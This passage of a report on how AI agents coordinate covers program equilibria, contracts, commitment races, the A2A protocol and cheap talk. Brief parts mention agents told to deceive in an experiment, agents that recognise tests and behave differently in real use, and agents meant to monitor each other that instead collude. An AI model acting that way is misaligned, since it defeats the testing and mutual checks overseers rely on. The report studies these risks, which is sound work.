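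When this program meets a copy of itself, each copy yields only if it can first prove that the other yields. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this apparent circularity. Let S be the statement that the program yields against its copy.

1. If a short enough proof of S exists, the search finds it and the program yields, so S is true.
2. Anyone can prove step 1 just by reading the code.
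3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□S → S) → □S.
4. So a proof of S exists, both searches find it, and both agents yield.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the argument still works when proofs are limited to length k, provided k is large enough. The program also cannot be exploited. It yields only after proving that the other side yields, and a sound proof system proves only true statements, so no opponent can get a payoff of 7 against it.

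The exact wording of these programs matters and is easy to get wrong. Two copies of the more trusting program "Yield unless there is a proof that you will claim" both claim when k is large, because Löb's theorem now applies to the statement that they claim. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when the trusting program meets the cautious one, a question that Critch and his co-authors had left open. Swapping "Yield" and "Claim" everywhere turns one program into the other, and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the cautious program, so it claims and gets 7, while the trusting one yields and gets 2.

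Proof search needs code written in a precise language, and although the search is finite, it takes too much computing to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues therefore worked out mathematically what the programs would do. Their computer-checked version is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over two months. Some pairings remain undecided. If one program's action depends on another program's search having failed, the first needs a proof of that failure, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit.

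### Cooperation by simulation

In Oesterheld's alternative, each program simulates how the other would act against it and does the same. If both programs always did this, they would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Each program in the shared pool therefore yields outright with a small probability ε and simulates the other only the rest of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that yields outright. The program that simulated it then yields too, and so on back to the start. With ε at 5%, each agent needs about 20 program runs on average.

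An agent that always claims would meet a yielding partner only 5% of the time and average 0.35. More generally, if an agent claims with probability p against this program, the program claims with probability (1 − ε)p, and the agent's average payoff is

6 + p(1 − 4(1 − ε)) − 3(1 − ε)p².

For any ε below 3/4, this is highest at p = 0, so always yielding is best. Both firms still yield even if they word their programs differently and choose different values of ε.

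The method requires that each agent can run the other's code and that the programs finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles the second requirement by assigning a default action, such as defection, to any program that never stops. Having more than two agents is a harder problem. With three, a program that simulates has to run two others, so each program starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, the expected number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the approach to three or more players. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, that paper also shows that simulation without shared randomness cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

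### Contracts with payments

Agents can also bind themselves to pay each other. Suppose the two firms sign a contract under which an agent that claims pays 2 to an agent that yields. If A claims and B yields, the payoffs change from 7 and 2 to 5 and 4. Yielding is now best for each agent whatever the other does (6 instead of 5 if the other yields, and 4 instead of 0 if the other claims). Both yield, each firm gets 6, and neither agent pays the other. Any payment above 1 also works in the social dilemma. In the earlier scheme, an outsider promised the payments and would have had to pay for this outcome in every period.

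Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues studied such contracts among learning agents in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). They proved that when agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of binding payments, the equilibria in which players act sensibly at every point in the game reach the highest total payoff. Language models also used contracts well in tests by Tewolde and colleagues.

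A contract takes effect only if both sides sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a real-estate office with a large stack of possible contracts, many of which would benefit both buyer and seller. Both sides signing any one of these is an equilibrium, so they still have to coordinate on which one to sign. A firm that expects to get 7 without a contract also has no reason to sign one that gives it 6.

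### Language models as readers of code

Proof and simulation both need code that a program can analyse or run, but an AI agent's behaviour usually comes from a neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and that the weights have no clear meaning to the network receiving them. No method can verify the behaviour of every possible program, either. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to read it, accepting that the reading will be approximate.

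Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' revealing names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that use randomness were harder to classify.

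Similar accuracy might be enough for the shared pool. Suppose each agent yields if it judges the other's program to be cooperative, each misjudges a cooperative program 12% of the time, and the errors are independent. Both agents then yield in 77% of periods and jam the pool in about 1%, and each firm averages 5.6. But the test used programs from a public library, which were not written to fool a language model.

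In a second experiment, copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each game had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one of its own. The two programs then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other's. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

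Every type did best when paired with the honest cooperators. The deceptive agents exploited the honest cooperators only moderately and did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. In a simulated population where types that earned more became more common, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only honest cooperators and one with only deceptive agents.

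This is only partial evidence for program equilibrium. The programs inspected the opponent's code mostly in the first stage. After that, the agents adapted between stages and wrote programs that responded to past moves. Simple reciprocity can sustain cooperation over ten rounds even if the programs never read each other's code, though the shared-pool game lasts only one round.

### How much do agents need to see?

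Real agents will usually have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight hand-written programs, none of them language models, that play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives only a probability for each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the probability that its opponent deserves cooperation reaches a threshold, called caution. Transparency ranges from 0, where these probabilities reveal nothing about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it.

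Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough if the signals came from how the programs behave, and 0.07 if they came from how similar the code looks. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the undecided pairings. The researchers worry about agents that are supposed to check each other, because this cooperation would then be collusion.

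In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player's strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. A language model reads both documents and decides whether the strategy of one player, the dictator, implies splitting a sum equally or taking it all. Glass matched nine documents against each other and themselves, with each in both roles. Payoffs grow more slowly than the money received, so receiving half the sum raises a player's payoff by about five times as much as giving half away lowers the dictator's.

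| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The table leaves out four other conditional strategies, which scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so the decisions depended little on which model read the documents. Having a model read the documents has an advantage over requiring exact copies, since a stray space changes nothing. But the players now rely on a judge, which is a third party even though it has no plan of its own.

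### Promises that do not fit together

Some conditional promises contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the shared pool, if A promises to do what B does and B promises to do the opposite of A, no pair of actions keeps both promises. If each promises to do what the other does, two pairs of actions keep both promises, and one of them is the jam. Two Mirror documents in Glass's game also leave the outcome undetermined. The judge chose to share, on the grounds that reciprocity is cooperative in spirit, but the documents didn't require that choice.

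Kalai and colleagues avoid contradictions by letting each promise depend only on the text of the other promise, not on the resulting action. Every pair of texts must then lead to exactly one pair of actions, and someone, such as the newspaper that prints the advertisements, has to reject texts that don't meet this requirement.

Well-defined promises can still conflict. The strategies Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with cooperators and refuse to share with Selfish. But the coalition punishes Generous for supporting takers, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous, so the two take from each other. Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. About 80% of the populations, which started from random mixes, ended with the coalition among the survivors and 20% with Chivalry, and total payoffs were nearly the same in both cases. Each side loses far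 more from this conflict than it could gain by having its own rule prevail. Two firms could end up in the same conflict if each gives its agents a sensible punishment rule, even if neither meant to exploit the other.

### Racing to commit first

A promise can also be unconditional. If A's agent binds itself to Claim and B's agent sees this, B does best to yield, and A gets 7. Schelling made the general point in the 1950s. But both agents can reason this way, and if both bind themselves before seeing the other's move, both claim and the pool jams.

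Suppose two agents can each bind immediately or wait. If both wait, they can exchange matching programs and get 6 each. If only one binds immediately, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both bind at the same moment, each gets 0. These are the payoffs of the shared-pool game, with "bind now" in place of Claim and "wait" in place of Yield, so the ability to commit has only moved the original problem to an earlier moment.

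Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this pressure could lead even very capable agents to commit too early. An agent gains by binding itself before it has learned much about the others, because what it learns might give it a reason to back down. Careful agents then lose out to hasty ones, and hasty agents sometimes make commitments that conflict.

An agent can respond by refusing to reward such behaviour. Against the program "Yield if your code equals mine, otherwise Claim", an agent that has bound itself to Claim gets nothing. But the threat deters only if it is in place and visible before the other agent commits. If B has not yet bound itself when it sees A's commitment, B gives up the 2 it could get by yielding if it carries out the threat. The defence is therefore also an early commitment, and two different defences can clash, as Chivalry and the coalition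 do.

The pool's operator could also remove the advantage of speed by collecting both programs in sealed form and opening them at a fixed time. Economists disagree about how far secrecy helps. Kalai and colleagues cite an argument by Katz and Shapiro that commitments nobody can observe do not really change a game's equilibrium, and a contrary result by Fershtman and Kalai under a stricter definition of equilibrium. Even with a fixed opening time, the firms would still have to work out which programs to submit.

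### Improvements that leave the dispute alone

Agents might instead accept that they disagree about who should give way and try to make the disagreement less harmful. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) discusses whether two people should play Chicken or take a sure $5 each. The answer depends on which equilibrium they would reach, and each may expect to win. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed avoiding this problem with a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off, however the players would have played.

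Softening the worst outcome does not qualify. Suppose the firms arrange for a jam to pay each of them 1 instead of 0. Claiming is then less risky, so at the new mixed equilibrium each agent claims half the time instead of a third. The pool jams in a quarter of periods, and each firm's average payoff falls from 4.67 to 4.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore requires the new game to have the same structure as the old one. Once actions that no sensible player would take are removed, each player's new payoff must be a fixed positive multiple of the old one plus a constant. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so players have no reason to play differently. The paper's example is a game of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra action, Concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, so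 player 2 would never choose it on its own.

The players agree to choose Dare or Swerve on paper only, and bind themselves to act on the result as follows.

| Choice on paper | Old payoffs | What they then do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | Dare–Dare with probability 5/12, otherwise Swerve–Swerve | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 Dares, 2 Swerves | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
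| Player 1 Swerves, 2 Dares | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, and none is lower than before. A player who expects to win the contest can accept this as readily as one who expects to lose. The argument assumes that people or programs play two games with the same structure in the same way, which is plausible but not certain.

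The shared pool has no such improvement, even with payments between the firms. The total is already as high as possible when both firms yield, so the payoff of 6 must stay at 6. A rescaling that keeps 6 fixed and raises the payoffs below it must lower the 7. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can also sell an outside party a contract that pays according to the choice on paper, improvements exist for almost any game in which the total payoff is not constant. But the firms then need a third party again, as a kind of insurer.

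*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other. Each firm writes a default program and adds a renegotiation clause. If the defaults would produce a wasteful result such as a jam, and both programs contain the clause, they switch to an outcome that is better for both firms. Neither firm is worse off as long as the defaults stay fixed. But a firm might write a bolder default once it knows that renegotiation will make a jam less harmful.

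### What holds an agent to its code

All of this assumes that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original game. In the shared pool, one firm would again claim and the other would yield. Firms that run their agents on their own servers, with private instructions, can easily make such hidden changes. Testing an agent from outside is a weak safeguard, because an agent that can recognize a test can behave well during it and differently in real use.

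Secure hardware could help by signing a statement of which program it has loaded. Something must still ensure that the agent does what the program outputs. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out the chosen actions. A firm could submit a cooperative program, let it return "Yield", and send a large job to the pool anyway.

A court can punish cheating afterwards if the cheated firm can show what happened and the loss is worth a lawsuit. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) works with commitments that others can verify after the event, which suit court enforcement better than promises about an agent's private reasoning. But courts are slow for agents that may share a pool thousands of times a day.

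A public ledger is faster. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, programs that run on a shared ledger, can read each other's code as Tennenholtz's programs do. Such a contract could hold a deposit from each firm and pay it out under the terms above. But it controls only what is on the ledger, and it would need an outside source to report which agent claimed the pool.

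The simplest enforcer for the two firms may be the pool's own scheduler. If it accepts jobs only from programs that both firms have deposited with it, the code the firms show each other is the code that runs, and its output determines who gets the capacity. The firms would then have to trust whoever operates the scheduler.

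## What does a standard such as A2A settle, and what does it leave open?

Recommendations, mediators and conditional promises all require agents to exchange messages, and agents from different makers often cannot do that without custom software. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard meant to remove this obstacle, specifies how one agent finds another, hands it a task and gets the result back. It has no rule for who should do what, so two agents that follow it can still overload a shared computing pool.

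### One task from start to finish

Suppose firm A's agent wants the pool's operator to run a job tonight, and the operator's agent handles such requests. Firm A's agent is then the client and the operator's agent is the server. The steps below follow version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* by the A2A Protocol Working Group.

The client starts by reading the server's Agent Card, a file at a standard location on the operator's website. The card gives the agent's name, skills, login requirements and addresses. A server can offer several ways to connect, in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it supports. Each skill has a name, a description and some tags. Rohit Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) points out that these have no standard meaning, so a language model or the developer's own rules must still match jobs to agents.

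The client then logs in using a method specified on the card, such as a secret key or a sign-in through a service like Google. It has to get the credentials outside A2A and send them with every request. Some servers show logged-in clients a longer card with details such as usage limits.

Now firm A's agent sends its first message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The server can answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work it creates a task and gives it an identifier. The client can wait for the result, check back from time to time, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the server an address to send them to. The task then moves through these states:

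| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has received the task |
| Working | The agent is working on it |
| Input required | The agent needs more information |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a login or permission before it can go on |
| Completed | The agent has finished |
| Failed | An error ended the task |
| Cancelled | A cancellation ended the task early |
| Rejected | The agent has declined the task |

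A ninth value marks tasks whose state is unknown. If the operator's agent needs to know how many processors the job requires, it switches the task to "input required" and asks. Firm A's agent replies with a message that quotes the task's identifier, and work resumes. The authorisation state works similarly, for instance when a person has to approve a risky step. If firm A's agent is doing the job for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent.

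The server returns a task's results as an "artifact", such as a report or a data file. The last four states in the table are final, so the server rejects further messages about a task that has reached one of them. A follow-up starts a new task, which the client can link to the old one by giving both the same context identifier.

Throughout, firm A's agent never sees the other agent's model, instructions, memory or tools. The specification's term for this is opaque execution. It lets a company sell an agent's work without revealing how the agent does it, and replace the model behind the agent without changing anything for clients. But it makes it hard to use programs that read each other's code before they act. An agent could send its code as a file, yet A2A offers no way to check that the sender runs it. Similarly, a digital signature on an Agent Card shows who issued the card and that nobody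 has altered it since, but not that the agent will behave as described.

### From KQML to the Agentic AI Foundation

Researchers designed languages for software agents long before language models existed. KQML, from the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA-ACL labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking, telling, proposing or refusing. FIPA-ACL also gave the labels formal definitions based on what the sender believes and intends.

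Neither language spread far beyond research. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 agent protocols, say this was because developers had to build and maintain a formal vocabulary for each subject, and because the languages fitted poorly with ordinary web services. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, put more weight on the agents, which could do too little to make a complicated standard worth adopting. Language models can usually work out what a plain sentence means, so a standard can now do without a formal vocabulary, and agents built on them can do enough to be worth connecting.

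Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and handed the project to the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, on 23 June. IBM had its own standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which treated agents as ordinary web services, and merged it into A2A that August. The project froze its first stable version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026 and issued version 1.0.1 in May. On 17 August A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Ghumare's guide, published over the following two weeks, still treats 1.0 as current, and small updates such as 1.0.1 do not affect whether two agents can communicate.

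Other standards address related problems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents identities that don't depend on a central registry. Agora lets two agents use natural language to agree on a message format, which they save as a shared document. They then refer to the document by a short code computed from its text, and routine exchanges no longer need a language model.

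### Supporters are easier to count than users

More than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 supporting technology companies. Neither announcement defines support, which could mean anything from a public endorsement to a finished product.

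The best evidence of actual use is a handful of named products. The main example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) is Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia uses A2A to hand tasks to apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to such assistants so that they can start messages and calls. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run A2A agents on their cloud platforms, which shows that developers can use the standard but not how many do. The foundation also mentions production use in finance and supply chains but gives no count of agents or tasks. A2A's GitHub repository had about 25,000 stars by late August, but developers can star a repository without using the code.

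Not all A2A users are on the same version. Version 1.0 changed the message format, so software written for version 0.3 cannot read 1.0 messages. The official JavaScript toolkit only reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, an undated documentation page, describes a service that uses 0.3. A server can offer both versions, but a 0.3 client that contacts a 1.0-only server gets an error, so two firms that both support A2A may still be unable to exchange messages.

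### Arriving, parsing and agreeing

Interoperability can mean that messages arrive, that the receiver can parse their format, or that both sides understand them in the same way, including what each has now undertaken to do. Yuan, Lyu and their co-authors use roughly these levels, which they call the communication, syntactic and semantic layers, and score each protocol on three features per level. Their scores for the standards discussed here are:

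| Level | Feature | A2A | MCP | IBM's ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive | Transport | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | Live updates | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| | Security | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Formats match | Message structure | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | Task stages | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| | Error reports | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly |
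| Meanings match | Clarification | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| | Shared context | yes | no | partly | yes | yes |
| | Verification | partly | no | no | yes | yes |

The scores are judgements about written specifications, not test results. The survey's account of A2A uses command names from before version 1.0, and some of its general complaints about agent protocols no longer apply to A2A. For instance, each request now includes a version number, and the "rejected" state distinguishes a refusal from a failure.

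The marks for shared meaning look generous, though. The survey's example is a request to book a flight to Springfield, where the receiving agent asks which Springfield the client means. A2A gives the agent a way to ask, but the agent has to notice the ambiguity first. Suppose firm B's agent agrees to "yield tonight". In the shared-pool game, yielding means running a smaller job, but the firms may have different ideas of how small it must be, or of when tonight ends if they are in different time zones. If each agent finds the answer obvious, neither will ask. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco quoted in the Linux Foundation's April announcement, described A2A as "the syntactic layer" and saw richer semantics as work still to come.

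A2A has no way to express obligations. Apart from its content, a message shows only whether it comes from the client or the server. FIPA-ACL had labels for proposing and accepting, but in A2A "I promise to yield" is text like any other. Agora would help a little. The firms could write their rule for the pool into a shared document, and matching codes would show that both had the same text. That would prevent arguments about wording, but neither firm would be any more bound to comply.

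Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five standards for rules by which a group of agents can make decisions together. They scored each standard from 0 to 2 on membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human and an audit trail. A2A scored 1 out of 12, for partial support of membership, and none of the five had any form of voting. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, agents voted on which mediator to use. Two firms could send such ballots over A2A, but they would first have to agree on a voting rule and on who counts the votes.

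One of A2A's scores of zero seems harsh, because the authorisation state lets an agent stop until a person approves a step, which is at least a partial form of referral to a human. But that state applies to a single task, and Kang and Diponegoro were asking about group decisions.

### The shared pool over A2A

Suppose the two firms' agents try to settle the shared-pool game by contacting each other directly. Firm A's agent reads the other's card and sends "We will Claim tonight, please Yield." Firm B's agent can agree, reject the task or ask for something in return. It has little reason to accept the worse role, but if it did, neither side would gain by breaking the agreement. The agents could instead agree that both will yield, but then each would gain by claiming, and A2A does not prevent this.

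Both agents might also send the same request at the same moment, creating two tasks, one on each firm's server. A2A keeps the updates within one task in order, but it has no rule for which of two tasks takes priority. If both agents insist, the pool jams. The firms could agree that the client claims and the server yields, using the two roles as labels, like Leader and Follower in DivvyBench. But each firm would then hurry to send the first message.

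The A2A specification defines eleven operations. Two send messages, four read, list, cancel or follow tasks, four manage notification settings, and one fetches the extended Agent Card. None of them reserves a resource, sets an order of turns or makes a promise binding. Even after accepting a task, the server can reject it if it decides it can't or won't continue.

The remedies from earlier sections can nevertheless run on top of A2A:

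- **A public coin.** A third agent could toss the coin as a task that both firms follow. A server has to send everyone who follows a task the same updates in the same order.
- **Private recommendations.** The third agent could open a separate task for each firm, because a server may only show a client the tasks it has permission to see.
- **A mediator.** Each firm could delegate by sending the mediator a task.

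In each case A2A only carries the messages. The third agent's own code contains the odds, the plan and the response to a firm that stays out.

The pool's operator could also offer "reserve the pool" as a skill, accept the first request and reject the second. This works because the operator controls the pool, but A2A leaves the details open. For example, a reservation could be a task that stays open until the job runs, which a firm could cancel to give up its slot. It could also be a task that ends at once with a confirmation, but a server won't cancel a completed task, so the operator would have to provide another way to release the slot. If the connection drops and a client gets no reply, it may send its request again. A2A allows servers to detect duplicates but doesn't require them to, so the firm could end up with two slots.

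An extension could standardise all this. Extensions can add new kinds of data, operations and task states, and a server can list one as compulsory on its Agent Card and turn away clients that don't support it. By June 2026 there were four official example extensions, for purposes such as timestamps and tracing, and Kang and Diponegoro found none for group decisions. They excluded resource allocation from their study, so someone may have written a reservation extension that they did not look for. The two firms would also need to pick the same extension, but this is a fairly mild matching problem because they can settle it once, in advance.

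People do build on A2A in this way. The Agent Payments Protocol, for example, handles payment authorisation between agents. Google lists it among the protocols created with A2A's extension model, and more than 60 organisations supported it by April 2026. Two firms that wanted the previous section's contract, under which an agent that claims pays 2 to an agent that yields, would still have to write that rule themselves and find someone to report who claimed.

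### Locks, bids and two-phase commit

Decades before A2A, computer scientists worked on how programs can share resources and divide up tasks. The simplest tool is a lock, a record that only one program can hold at a time. A program checks whether the lock is free and takes it in a single step, so two programs can't both take it at once.

In the shared pool, the agent with the lock would claim and the other would yield. This works even if the pool never checks who has the lock, because an agent that knows the other holds it and expects the other to claim does best by yielding. The lock acts as a public signal, much like the coin. In the social dilemma, where each firm gets 3 from a jam, the agent without the lock would claim anyway, so the pool itself would have to refuse that agent's jobs.

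Locks should also expire in case the holder crashes. Programs that need several locks should take them in a fixed order, or two programs may each wait forever for a lock the other holds. A lock on the Linux kernel would have stopped the Claude agents in Anthropic's example from overwriting each other's fixes, but since the kernel was a single task, all but one of the agents would have had nothing to do.

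The Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, is a procedure for assigning tasks to agents. A manager announces a task, the available agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. Developers can reproduce these steps with A2A messages, but they have to define the bids and the award themselves.

Smith designed the Contract Net for machines with a common goal, where a bid was an honest statement of how well placed a machine was to do the work. Rival firms bidding for the pool could both say that their jobs were urgent. Making the winner pay would discourage this, but how well the firms do depends on who gets the money. Claiming is worth 5 more to each firm than yielding, so each would bid up to 5. If the winner paid 5 to the operator, both firms would end up with 2. If the winner instead paid 2.5 to the other firm, both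 would get 4.5, which is the average they would get with the coin, but without depending on chance.

Two-phase commit is a protocol for changes that must happen everywhere or nowhere, such as a transfer between two databases. In the first phase, a coordinator asks each participant whether it can make the change. A participant that answers yes must stay ready to make it and can no longer back out on its own. In the second phase, the coordinator tells all participants to make the change if every one answered yes, and otherwise to drop it.

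Suppose firm A needs both time on the pool and a fast network link from another supplier, and neither is useful alone. Its agent sends two tasks over A2A. The pool may confirm the booking before the network supplier rejects the other request, leaving firm A with a completed task that it cannot cancel. A2A has no "ready but not yet committed" state that would let the agent secure both before confirming either. Two-phase commit has such a state, but participants can be left holding resources if the coordinator fails after they have agreed to commit.

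Two-phase commit also relies on the participants to do what they agreed to do, which is reasonable when one company runs all the databases. If the two firms used it to agree that both would yield, either could agree and then claim anyway. An extension could add the missing messages to A2A fairly easily, but the pool would still have to enforce the result.

### What neutral stewardship covers

When the Linux Foundation took over A2A, it promised to keep the standard vendor neutral. The founding members were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Under the Agentic AI Foundation, the project has a policy for introducing new versions and retiring old features, and it publishes its technical steering meetings.

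Neutral stewardship is meant to stop any single company from reshaping the standard to suit its own products. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A's supporters, who include direct competitors, would not stay together under any other arrangement. This seems right, though the foundation has a stake in the claim. Neutrality doesn't guarantee stability, however, since version 1.0 broke compatibility with 0.3 when A2A was already under the Linux Foundation. Ghumare sees the practical benefit as knowing where people will argue about the next breaking change.

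The foundation's neutrality also covers only the standard itself. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so whoever runs a catalogue can decide which agents clients find first. The Linux Foundation's plans in April 2026 included work on registries. No one checks how a service treats its clients either, so a pool operator could comply fully with A2A and still always let firm A go first.

### What rival standards would cost

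Without a common standard, developers have to connect each pair of systems separately. Connecting ten agent frameworks this way takes 45 connections, but a shared standard reduces that to ten, one for each framework. If two standards split the market, developers must support both or use a translator between them. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues list what such a translator has to reconcile: how agents connect, find each other and log in, how they format data, and which stages a task goes through. A new version of either standard can break the translator. Some features are also impossible to translate. If one standard had a "ready but not yet committed" state and the other did not, no translator could make an agent using the other standard hold a booking open.

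Yuan, Lyu and their co-authors accept that some variety among protocols is justified, because they do different jobs. MCP and A2A complement each other, and one foundation now hosts both. A single standard also has a drawback, since any flaw in it affects everyone who uses it.

When standards do the same job, choosing between them is itself a coordination game. It resembles the battle of the sexes, because each side would like the others to adopt its own standard. IBM gave way by merging ACP into A2A four months after Google launched A2A, when neither standard had many users who would have to switch.

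## Does talking, or sharing a written rule, make agents coordinate?

Two agents that can exchange messages, over A2A or any other channel, can tell each other what they plan to do. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the receiver can't check them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues against assuming, as economists sometimes do, either that such talk leads to efficient outcomes or that nobody will believe it. Whether talk helps depends on what the speaker would gain from being believed.

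### When is a message believable?

Suppose two agents have the same goal and two tasks to do, and the first says "I will take task A." If the second believes this, it takes task B, and the first then does best by taking A. Game theorists call such a statement self-committing. It is also self-signalling, meaning the speaker wants its partner to believe it only if it is true. An agent that planned to take B would want its partner to take A, so it would have no reason to claim A for itself. Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games* that Farrell held a self-committing statement deserves belief, while Aumann argued that it must also be self-signalling.

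The shared-pool game shows why Aumann's condition matters. Suppose agent A tells agent B, "I will Claim." The message is self-committing, because B will yield if it believes the message, and claiming is then A's best choice. But A is better off when B yields, whatever A does itself (7 instead of 0 if A claims, 6 instead of 2 if A yields). A would therefore send the message even if it planned to yield, so B learns nothing from it.

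A has no reason to volunteer "I will Yield", because if B believes it, B claims and A gets only 2. A might say it as part of an agreement that both will yield, but that agreement is not self-enforcing, because each agent would gain by breaking it.

A longer conversation does not remove this limit. When it ends, both agents have read the same messages, so talk can achieve no more than a public signal. Their total payoff is therefore at most 9.33, compared with 10.5 under private recommendations and 12 under binding promises.

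### How much talk can achieve when interests differ

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, where the payoffs resemble the battle of the sexes. He found that talk produces some coordination, but never complete coordination if the firms' interests conflict even slightly.

A variant of the shared pool shows how much talking can help. Suppose the operator shuts the pool down when nobody claims it, so each firm gets 0 instead of 6 if both agents yield. Without talk, each agent claims with probability 7/9 at the mixed equilibrium. Exactly one claims 35% of the time, and each firm's average payoff is 1.56. Now suppose both agents first announce a plan simultaneously, follow their plans if they are compatible, and otherwise randomise as before. At the new equilibrium, each announces "Claim" 92% of the time.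 Exactly one agent claims 44% of the time, and each firm's average payoff is 1.97. Further rounds of announcements add almost nothing, because the average cannot exceed 2, which is what an agent gets by giving way at once.

In the original shared-pool game, announcements of this kind do not help. An agent that gives way gets 2, while one that keeps insisting falls back on the mixed equilibrium and gets 4.67, so both agents announce "Claim" every time.

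The firms could earn more using the same channel if they agreed in advance how to read the messages. They could play rock-paper-scissors over it, sending their moves simultaneously and replaying ties, and let the winner claim. This would work like the public coin, but without a third party to toss it. In the variant, each firm would then average 4.5 instead of 1.97.

### Two programmers and a message channel

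When agents do share a goal, the theory suggests that simple messages should be enough. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested this on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same code. The features usually touch the same lines, but the researchers wrote joint solutions to prove that they are compatible. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines.

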